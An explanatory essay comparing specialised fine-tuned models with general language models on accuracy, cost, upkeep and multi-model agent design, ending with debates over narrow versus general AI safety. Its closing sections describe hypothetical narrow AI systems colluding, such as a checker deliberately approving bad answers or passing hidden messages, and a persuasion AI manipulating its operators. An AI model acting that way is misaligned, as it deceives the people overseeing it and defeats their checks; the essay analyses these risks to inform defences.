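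The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey. On questions from an independent benchmark, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. An earlier study found general tools ahead of OpenEvidence, but it took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account and used only 12 graders. In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ask the two kinds of tool different things, so a hospital should compare them on questions from its own staff.

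### What decides the outcome

A trained model has its biggest advantage when the task is fixed but nobody has written down all its rules. In Šuppa and Kopčan's example of sorting hateful posts, the human labellers had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even without a call to violence. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the labellers had given it to 150. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found a similar pattern. Prompted general models did well at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but most did worse than a trained model at identifying genre and topic, which depend on specific guidelines.

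Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating such unwritten rules to the prompt, which raised the score by 2.5 points. Their full automatic search for better questions raised it by 14.4 points, so unwritten rules are probably only part of the explanation.

Learning the labellers' rules isn't always good for the user. In the discharge notes, the labellers' rule was to mark every sentence in certain sections as an instruction to the patient, whatever it was about. A general model that also marked "please stop taking this medication" as a medication change often lost points. The trained models met the specification in the labels more closely, but a doctor looking for medication changes might prefer the general model's answer.

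The number of labelled examples matters most when there are many possible answers. Jev matched the paper's model on 5 of 6 test sets with two possible labels and on none of the 5 with more than 300. A general model may have only the names of such labels to work from, while a trained model has learned from examples of how people use them. But this advantage depends on having enough examples of each label, and rare cases often have few.

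Outside knowledge helps with rare cases. Meher also fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small general-purpose text model, on the same attacks. It was almost as good as ConfliBERT on common types, but found only 40 of 154 hijackings, while ConfliBERT found 98. The training data contained just 613 hijackings, and ConfliBERT's earlier training on text about conflict probably made up for some of the shortage.

Gemini's broad training helped in the same way. Its accuracy was ten points lower than the fine-tuned ModernBERT's, but its macro F1 was higher (0.602 versus 0.580). Macro F1 gives hijackings the same weight as bombings and armed assaults, which mostly determine accuracy. Gemini's macro F1 was higher even though its F1 was only 0.07 for the "Unknown" category, whose boundaries it could not learn from the name. The sample of 2,000 attacks probably contained few hijackings, so the ranking on rare types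 is uncertain.

Some uses combine the difficulties. In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) argue for using small models by default, but they prefer large general models for combining material from many subjects, answering questions that need extensive knowledge that can't be looked up, and making safety-critical judgements when conditions have changed. Changed conditions can include situations that have never happened before, so a hospital, for example, would have no examples of them to train a model on.

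The task's description may not be enough to predict which model will perform best. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell in advance which labels a general model would understand from their names. Trying a prompt on a few hundred labelled items is an easy way to find out, and the practices would need labelled letters for testing anyway.

A general model can also be more accurate if the application lets it skip items. Jev was less accurate than the paper's model on 6 of the 13 test sets where the comparison was possible. On three of these six, it usually reached the paper's accuracy when it answered only the items it was confident about, 41% to 87% of the total. The practices could use this approach because unanswered letters go to a pharmacist, but Clause 8 allows the model to refer only 1 in 5 letters.

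### How comparisons mislead

A general model may have seen the test questions during training. If it has memorised the answers, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. *LiveMedBench* tries to avoid this problem. Šuppa and Kopčan did not check for it. One of the general products they tested was Clef, whose developers had reported results on two datasets underlying several of the test sets. A trained model can also have an unfair advantage, because its training and test examples usually come from the same source and the same labellers. Meher reduced this advantage by training on attacks from before 2017 and testing on later ones.

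Researchers also tend to put more effort into one side of a comparison. Meher gave the general models a single prompt with no examples, so the 14-point gap probably exaggerates what a user would lose. In a test of classifying posts as for or against something, Šuppa and Kopčan raised Jev's score from 60.7 to 77.0 by automatically improving the questions, while the trained model scored 81.2. If they had used only a single prompt, the gap would have looked about five times as large. The physicians' study had the opposite problem if OpenEvidence had tuned its product for such questions, because the general models received little instruction.

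A correctly calculated score can still be used in the wrong comparison. Dalmia and colleagues appear to compare scores from two different tasks when they claim that GPT-5.2 beat the BERT model at deciding which sentences needed action. They give macro F1 scores of 0.895 for GPT-5.2 and 0.668 for BERT, but 0.668 is also BERT's average over the seven categories. On the F1 score for finding sentences that need action, which they list for both models, BERT leads by 0.866 to 0.813.

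Using a language model as the judge can also change the ranking. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat the physicians' comparisons, it strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' rankings.

Cost estimates often leave out labelling. Meher puts the cost of fine-tuning ModernBERT at $5 to $15 in rented computing, but the labels already existed. Labelling 170,623 attacks at 30 seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. At the same rate, the 876 to 1,500 labels in Šuppa and Kopčan's experiments would take 7 to 13 hours.

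### The break-even volume

A team that expects similar accuracy from both options can compare their costs:

break-even volume = (cost of building and upkeep) / (general model's cost per call − specialised model's cost per call)

Meher collected prices in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 per million tokens of input and $3.00 per million tokens of output. Classifying one attack took about 350 tokens of input and 30 of output, so a call cost

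350 × $0.50/10⁶ + 30 × $3.00/10⁶ = $0.000265

Suppose a company spends $10,000 on building a classifier for similar short texts and $10,000 a year on upkeep, and running it costs $0.00001 per call. It recovers its costs in the first year at these volumes:

| General model | Cost per call | Calls needed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.000500 | 41 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.000265 | 78 million |
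| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.000102 | 216 million |
| Jev | $0.000050 | 500 million |

Jev's price is the median from Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, whose texts varied in length, so the last row is only roughly comparable. Gemini's row works out to more than 200,000 calls a day. An email provider that scans for spam easily exceeds that number, but few hospitals would.

The practices' volume is much smaller. If a letter takes 1,500 tokens of input and 300 of output, it costs $0.003 at Claude Haiku's prices, so 25,000 letters a year cost $75. Labelling even 500 letters for training would take two pharmacists 44 hours in total, or about $2,700 if an hour costs $60. At a saving of $0.003 per letter, the practices would need to process almost 900,000 letters to recover that, which would take about 36 years.

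The model accounts for a tiny part of what each letter costs the practices. A pharmacist spends 48 seconds checking the eight entries, which costs $0.80. If the model refers the letter, the pharmacist instead spends 160 seconds typing, which costs $2.67. Reducing the referral rate by one percentage point saves about $0.019 per letter, which is six times the general model's cost. A trained model would recover its labelling cost within a year if its referral rate were six percentage points lower than the general model's.

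To account for some of this, Sharma and Mehta suggest dividing the total cost by the number of tasks completed successfully, which raises the measured cost of a cheap model that often fails. For the letters, the total should include the pharmacists' time and the harm from errors they miss. A small difference in accuracy could then outweigh any difference in price per call.

### How falling prices move the break-even volume

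The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other tests and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, for the models with the best combination of price and performance.

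The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole test. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses four times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's data also cover an earlier period (April 2023 to March 2025) than Gundlach's (April 2024 to November 2025), so the later study misses some of the earliest price cuts. The later study also includes almost ten times as many models per test.

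A falling price limits what a specialised model can save. Suppose a company makes v calls a year, a call to the general model now costs c, and the price of equal performance falls smoothly by a factor of k each year. The company's total bill for all future years is then

vc / ln k

Even a specialised model that costs nothing to run could not save more than this. The limit is surprisingly low:

| Yearly fall in price | Total future bill, in months of spending at today's price |
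|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 23 |
| 5 times | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 5 |
| 40 times | 3 |

In the earlier example, a company that makes 78 million calls a year to Gemini 3 Flash pays about $20,700 for them. If the price falls fivefold each year, its total future bill is about $12,900. The savings from a specialised model could cover the $10,000 spent on building it, but hardly any of the upkeep. The company might do better to use the general model now and reconsider if its call volume grows.

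The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of general models. The company benefits from lower prices only if it keeps switching to newer models and testing each one. Specialised models also become cheaper to build and run as hardware and open models improve. Prices may also fall more slowly for easy tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the lowest scores on a science test fell by a factor of only 1.7 per year, compared with 31 for the highest scores.

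A company that always moves to the most capable model may see its bill rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on these tests rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are getting bigger and reasoning for longer.

### Upkeep and changing requirements

Suppose the practices decide to record how a patient takes each medicine, for example by mouth or with an inhaler. With a general model, a developer adds a sentence to the prompt, and pharmacists add the new information to the labels of the test letters. With the letter model, pharmacists must also update the training letters, and the developers must retrain the model.

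This extra work is modest for one change. If a pharmacist needs 5 seconds per medicine, updating 500 training letters takes two pharmacists about 11 hours in all. But an organisation with ten limited-purpose models, each needing four such changes a year, would spend about 440 hours a year on training labels alone. Each model also needs somebody who remembers how the developers built it, which is hard to guarantee when people leave.

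Sharma and Mehta recommend retraining small models every week on examples of their recent failures. Under Clause 10, the letter model would have to pass every test again each week, and labelling 20,000 fresh entries would take more than five pharmacists working full time. The practices would probably do better to retrain once or twice a year.

*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) lists retraining costs, narrow coverage and limited adaptability among the drawbacks of specialised medical models. The paper also promotes a competing method, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs instead of retraining it, so its criticism isn't impartial. Still, the letter model has all three drawbacks.

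General models need upkeep too, but the supplier often decides when. Meher found that input prices for the tested models had changed by factors of 1.5 to 3 within a year. If a supplier withdraws a model, its customers have to test a replacement, even if their requirements haven't changed.

### Losses and gains that benchmarks don't measure

A benchmark compares two models on tasks that both can attempt, so it does not measure how useful a general model is for requests that nobody foresaw. For example, if the practices learn that a common antibiotic is in short supply, a pharmacist may want to find every recent letter that suggests a patient could take an alternative. The letter model can only list medicines. A general model could probably help the same afternoon, although nobody would have tested its reliability on this task.

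With limited-purpose models, each new job needs its own requirements document, training examples and acceptance tests. Many small jobs would not justify that effort, so people would keep doing them by hand. A general model also needs requirements and tests for each application where errors matter. The difference is therefore greatest for low-risk jobs, such as rewording a waiting-room notice, where a quick look at the general model's output is enough.

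However, a small trained model can be much faster. Meher's fine-tuned ModernBERT can classify the whole database of more than 200,000 attacks in under six minutes. Sending about 170,000 of them to a rented general model would take an estimated 14 hours. For the practices, with 100 letters a day, the difference would hardly matter. But a bank that checks card payments while customers wait at the till might be unable to use the slower model, however accurate it was.

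Running a model locally also keeps confidential data away from an outside company, and the model still works when the internet connection fails. The fine-tuned ModernBERT is a 700-megabyte file that runs on an ordinary computer. General models with downloadable weights can offer the same privacy, but they need more powerful hardware or are less accurate. Meher ran three locally, with 8 to 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, and they got only 31% to 52% of the attacks right. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B needed up to 56 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor.

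Owning the model file also makes its behaviour more stable. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (almost 3%) changed, nearly all of them low-confidence answers. A researcher who wants to repeat an analysis in five years can keep a copy of a trained classifier, but the rented model may no longer exist.

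## Can several limited-purpose models replace one general model?

The letter model can list medicines, but it can't sort the practices' messages or reword a notice for the waiting room. A general model can attempt all three jobs. To replace it, the practices would need several limited-purpose models and a way to pass work between them.

Some people propose replacing one general model with several limited-purpose models to make very advanced AI safer, while others want to make today's AI agents cheaper. Nearly all the experiments so far concern cost.

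### Proposals that aim at safety

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could eventually do every task people want done without any single system being a general-purpose agent. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text, and some services develop new services. When somebody needs something new, a development service builds a product that stays fixed while in use. Drexler points out that developers can test a stable product with a specific purpose extensively before releasing it.

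These services may contain a great deal of knowledge. A good translation service needs some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, but it only outputs translations. Drexler therefore limits how a system uses its knowledge more than what knowledge it has. Such a service could meet a "must not do" clause, but it might well fail a "must not be able to" clause if somebody stole and retrained the model.

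*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, describes a stricter plan. Conjecture wants to build systems out of simpler parts that reason in ways people can follow, so that a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Developers would minimize the computation that nobody understands and keep track of where they used it. They would also keep the system's abilities near the human level, where existing laws and institutions have some chance of coping with them. Conjecture admits this is a slower path to advanced AI. It also withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful systems, so outsiders can't judge whether the plan would work.

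Supporters of "bounded AI" look for systems with enough ability in one domain to bring large benefits, but too little ability elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. The protein-folding system AlphaFold is an existing example. If supporters are unsure whether a system is weak enough, they also want people to be able to stop it in time. This requires a good understanding of the domain, so they exclude risky, poorly understood work such as automating all of AI safety research.

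Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build powerful tools instead. His proposals include limits on computing power and stricter liability for the riskiest systems.

### Moving an agent to small models

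*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) argues that small models, fine-tuned for the purpose, could handle most of the requests AI agents send to large models, at lower cost. An agent's requests are typically similar to one another, and their long instructions confine the large model to a small part of its abilities. The paper estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

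They propose six steps for converting an existing agent:

1. Log the agent's calls to the large model, apart from its conversations with users.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal and confidential data.
3. Group similar calls automatically, to find recurring tasks such as summarising one type of document.
4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task.
5. Fine-tune each model on the examples of its task, possibly by distillation from the large model.
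6. Retrain the models, and the router that assigns requests to them, as new data arrive.

In this procedure, the developers infer the required tasks from logs of the agent's use, whereas requirements engineers would normally ask people what they need. Logs contain real requests, including odd ones that nobody would think of in a meeting, but they can miss rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests involves a particular emergency, a log of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

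A log records what the large model did, which may not be what it should have done. If the large model always overlooked allergies, its small replacement would learn to overlook them too. The large model may also be inconsistent. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a system whose developers re-ran a sample of logged requests on the original model, GPT-5.4-nano, and got the same answer only 72.7% of the time. The paper therefore uses this figure as the standard for judging how closely a small model should match the log. A professional scheduler also compared outputs without knowing their source, to separate real errors from harmless differences. This comparison is closer to validation because it doesn't treat the log as correct.

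Belcak and colleagues offer benchmark results and three estimates as evidence. They estimated, without testing the replacements, that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the large-model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. They also concede that a large model shared by many customers might still be cheaper, because its owner can keep the hardware busier.

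### What independent tests found

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on seven office and programming tasks. They first ran each model in a generic harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions, tools and checks. They then used another model to analyze the failures and rewrite the harness for each task.

| Model | Average success, generic harness | Average success, adapted harness |
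|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model | 89.7% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | 31.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) | 26.9% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3 (8 billion) | 9.5% | 25.0% |

With the adapted harness, Gemma cost $0.07 per task, about 4% of Gemini's $1.74. The harness for approving budget requests contained a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools and a check that stopped Gemma from sending the same message twice. Gemma's success rate on that task rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%. Adaptation worked best for repetitive work. In a controlled test, the average success rate fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as the researchers made the tasks more varied.

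The comparison may understate how well Gemini can perform, because an adapted harness might have improved its results too. Yang and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models, so the comparison doesn't test Belcak and colleagues' procedure, and the small models remained general-purpose. The adapted harness served much of the purpose of a specification, so the result supports using a cheap general model in a well-specified application at least as strongly as it supports using limited-purpose models.

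Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, found that small models do much better at answering single questions than at running a whole agent. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, no model with fewer than 5 billion parameters succeeded on more than 5.9% of the tasks when it planned and carried them out itself.

The researchers then had a large model write a program for each task. The program ran on the user's device and called a small model whenever it needed to interpret private data, such as an email. When a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, success on the easier set of tasks rose from 45.8% without a small model to 60.7% with a 9-billion-parameter one. A 2-billion-parameter model did just as well (61.3%). But when the model that wrote the programs could instead read all the data and choose each step itself, it succeeded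 on 81.0% of the tasks. The design protects privacy but lowers the success rate, and it still depends on a general model for planning.

Developers can also test models separately on each call an agent makes. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) did this for a home-automation system already in use and found calls that smaller models could take over without reducing task success. The models ranked differently from one call to another, and larger models were not always better, so an overall benchmark score would be a poor basis for choosing a model for each call.

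### A contract for each component

Engineers who build a system from several components have to divide its specification among them. They can do this with contracts. Each component's contract states what it may assume about its input and what it must deliver. The system meets its specification if:

- the operating domain satisfies the first component's assumptions
- each component delivers what the next one assumes
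- everything the components deliver, taken together, implies the specification.

The practices could divide the letter model's work like this:

| Component | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A scan from the operating domain | The letter's full text |
| Finder | The letter's full text | Every passage that names a medicine |
| Extractor | Passages about medicines that the patient should take | The drug, dose and frequency of each medicine |

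These contracts conflict. The finder must deliver every passage that names a medicine, including one under the heading "Medicines stopped", but the extractor's contract allows it to treat every passage as being about medicines to take. Both models could pass their own tests, because pharmacists would test the extractor on passages about medicines to take. Used together, the models would still list the warfarin that the doctor had stopped as a medicine to take. An engineer can find this mistake by comparing the table's rows before anyone trains a model.

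The contracts must also divide the permitted errors. Clause 4 allows fewer than 1 wrong dose in 1,000 entries. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the rates at which the three components introduce wrong doses, it is enough that

e₁ + e₂ + e₃ < 1/1,000

whether or not the errors are independent. An equal division gives each component a limit of 1 in 3,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 9,000 error-free entries for each component, or 27,000 in all, compared with 2,995 for a single model. The practices could test only the complete system, but they would then have to repeat that test whenever they replaced a component.

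Radovič and colleagues use something close to a contract. In their design, the program sends the small model a question and the relevant data. It can also specify the permitted answers or require a type of result, such as a number. If the answer is not in the data, the small model must report that.

The design also shows why a contract should cover failure messages. After the small model reported a missing answer, the large model wrote a new program, which failed in the same way 55.6% of the time, compared with at most 35.6% for every other type of error. Radovič and colleagues conclude that the large model received too little information about the cause of the failure.

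### When every component passes and the system fails

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a job, and a different component handles each step correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the job, the agent succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. A company that saw 20 test reports, each showing 99%, might be surprised to find almost one job in five going wrong.

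Suppose an agent has 20 components that each succeed on 99% of jobs. Their errors are rarely independent, and the agent's success rate depends on how much those errors overlap. The agent could succeed up to 99% of the time if all the components fail on the same difficult jobs, but only 80% of the time if no two ever fail on the same job. For the agent to reach 99% with independent errors, each component can fail only about once in 2,000 steps. Testing one component to that standard takes about 6,000 cases without an error, and testing all 20 takes about 120,000.

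A general model's risk of error also grows with each step if it takes 20 steps to do a job. But it may have the whole job in its input, which gives it a chance to correct an earlier mistake, while a component may receive only the previous component's output. Passing work between models also adds overhead. *Rethinking Scale* (2026) compared arrangements of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that a single agent with tools offered the best balance of performance and cost. Systems that routed work among several agents needed more coordination for little gain.

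Checks between steps can help considerably. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and something else then does the failed step correctly, only 1 step in 1,000 still goes wrong. The agent's success rate rises to

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

This assumes the checks never reject correct work. Even then, about one job in six needs help at least once, so the result depends heavily on what provides the help.

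### Routers and fallback to a general model

A router reads each request and chooses a model for it. *Switchcraft* (2026) tested a router built from DistilBERT, a small text model, on 12,282 requests that required an agent to use tools. The router chose among eight models and reduced the cost by 88%. Its accuracy was 82.73%, compared with 83.22% for the best single model, GPT-4.1. An earlier router, trained mainly on chat tests, achieved 77.47%, which was lower than the accuracy of a simple rule based on length. A router is itself a limited-purpose model, so it needs its own operating domain and acceptance criteria.

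Small language models may be too slow or inaccurate to route requests. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) set a target of 85% accuracy within two seconds, and none of the models it tested met both requirements. In one of its experiments, accuracy ranged from 40.0% to 78.3%.

A cascade avoids having to predict which model a request needs. It tries a small model first and uses a large one only if the small one seems to be failing. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) uses the time taken as the sign of difficulty, and restarts the task on a large model if the small one takes too long. If a share q of tasks needs the large model, the average cost is

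cost of small model + q × cost of large model

At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, trying Gemma first and using Gemini only when Gemma fails is cheaper than always using Gemini, unless more than 96% of tasks need Gemini. Detecting failure is the harder problem, because a small model can also give a wrong answer quickly.

The large model also brings back the difficulties of specifying a general model. It receives the requests that didn't suit the other models, so its inputs are unusual and there may be no representative sample to test it on. An attacker might write a request that the small models reject in order to reach the large one. The same limits on outputs and permissions should therefore apply whichever model handles a request. The practices avoid the problem by sending difficult letters to a pharmacist instead, but this works only while there are few enough letters for the pharmacist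 to handle.

### Could a set of services become a general agent?

Drexler argues that a set of services covering every task need not amount to a general agent, because many systems with separate goals don't automatically share a single goal. One service can propose a plan and another criticise it, and the user can consult either. He compares the whole to the world economy, which acquires resources and improves technology without being a single decision-maker.

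Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. He warns that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for research on how to prevent it. A system that accepts any request also has no stated operating domain, even if each of its components does. The component that divides unexpected requests into tasks, which is the large model in Radovič and colleagues' design, has to handle that full range of requests.

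Yoshua Bengio and colleagues also raised the concern in 2025 that narrow systems might collude. For example, a model meant to check another model's work might deliberately approve bad answers. Drexler considers such collusion easy to prevent. Some systems, such as a fixed translation function, can't negotiate at all. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other's actions. Developers can instead use many different systems, give them different information and have each answer once without remembering earlier cases.

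This reply is an argument rather than an experimental result, and cheap ways of building components may undermine it. Developers who follow Belcak and colleagues' procedure can train every small model on one large model's outputs. Even without collusion, a checker trained this way may miss the same errors as the model it checks. A contract for the checker could require different training data and a different base model. Restricting a component's output to a few labels would also leave it little room to pass hidden messages.

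### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

A model that only designs poisons has a limited purpose, and it could meet an excellent specification written by its developers. Validation therefore has to examine the intended use as well as the test results. Drexler himself says that AI services could do harm by helping criminals, making entertainment more addictive or helping somebody build a dangerous general agent.

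Some tasks that seem narrow require broad abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that would only talk to politicians and persuade them to ban dangerous AI development. To be superhumanly persuasive, it would need to predict people's reactions in detail, and it could use the same ability to manipulate its operators. The supplement compares this to training an AI to drive red cars and being surprised that it can drive blue ones. This objection is strong for open-ended conversation, but it hardly applies to a network that only outputs boxes around pedestrians.

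### Does competition favour general systems?

Gwern Branwen argues in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise people. They don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and they can learn more effectively by choosing their own data and computations. The essay is mainly about autonomy, but generality also has commercial advantages, because a supplier can sell one general model for thousands of jobs, including jobs that nobody listed in advance. ARIA also moved away from specialised systems because general models were improving rapidly.

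Drexler expects much less pressure to build general agents. He argues that if services can develop new services, a general agent adds little that customers would pay for. General language models have become far more important since he wrote this in 2019, which counts against his view that development was heading towards collections of specialised systems. But many products built on these models still provide separate services, so his argument about agents may still hold. Yang and colleagues' results also show that cost can be a reason to use smaller models for repetitive work, at least when developers can adapt the harness.

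Aguirre proposes rules that would make the most dangerous combination of properties illegal or expensive to build, rather than relying on the market to favour safer systems. The rules would need to apply to competitors in other countries too, or companies there could gain an advantage by ignoring them.

### Is a safe system too weak to matter?

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that an AI weak enough to be safe without further precautions would be too weak to stop someone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. One proposal it considers is an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks. Such a system might be safe, but nobody has identified a theorem whose proof would solve the problem, and "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement that the system could prove.

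The supplement also compares Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with ChatGPT. Deep Blue had little effect on the economy because it could only play chess, whereas ChatGPT's generality made people expect large economic changes. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample because it has been very useful to biologists despite its narrow task. But it does not stop anyone from building superintelligence, as the supplement's much higher standard requires.

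This is a serious problem for Conjecture, which hopes its bounded systems could speed up alignment research and help the world through the most dangerous period of AI development. Supporters of bounded AI face a similar problem if they want it to replace most of what superintelligence could offer. Neither problem is an objection to Belcak and colleagues' plan to reduce the cost of agents, or to a model that saves pharmacists some typing.
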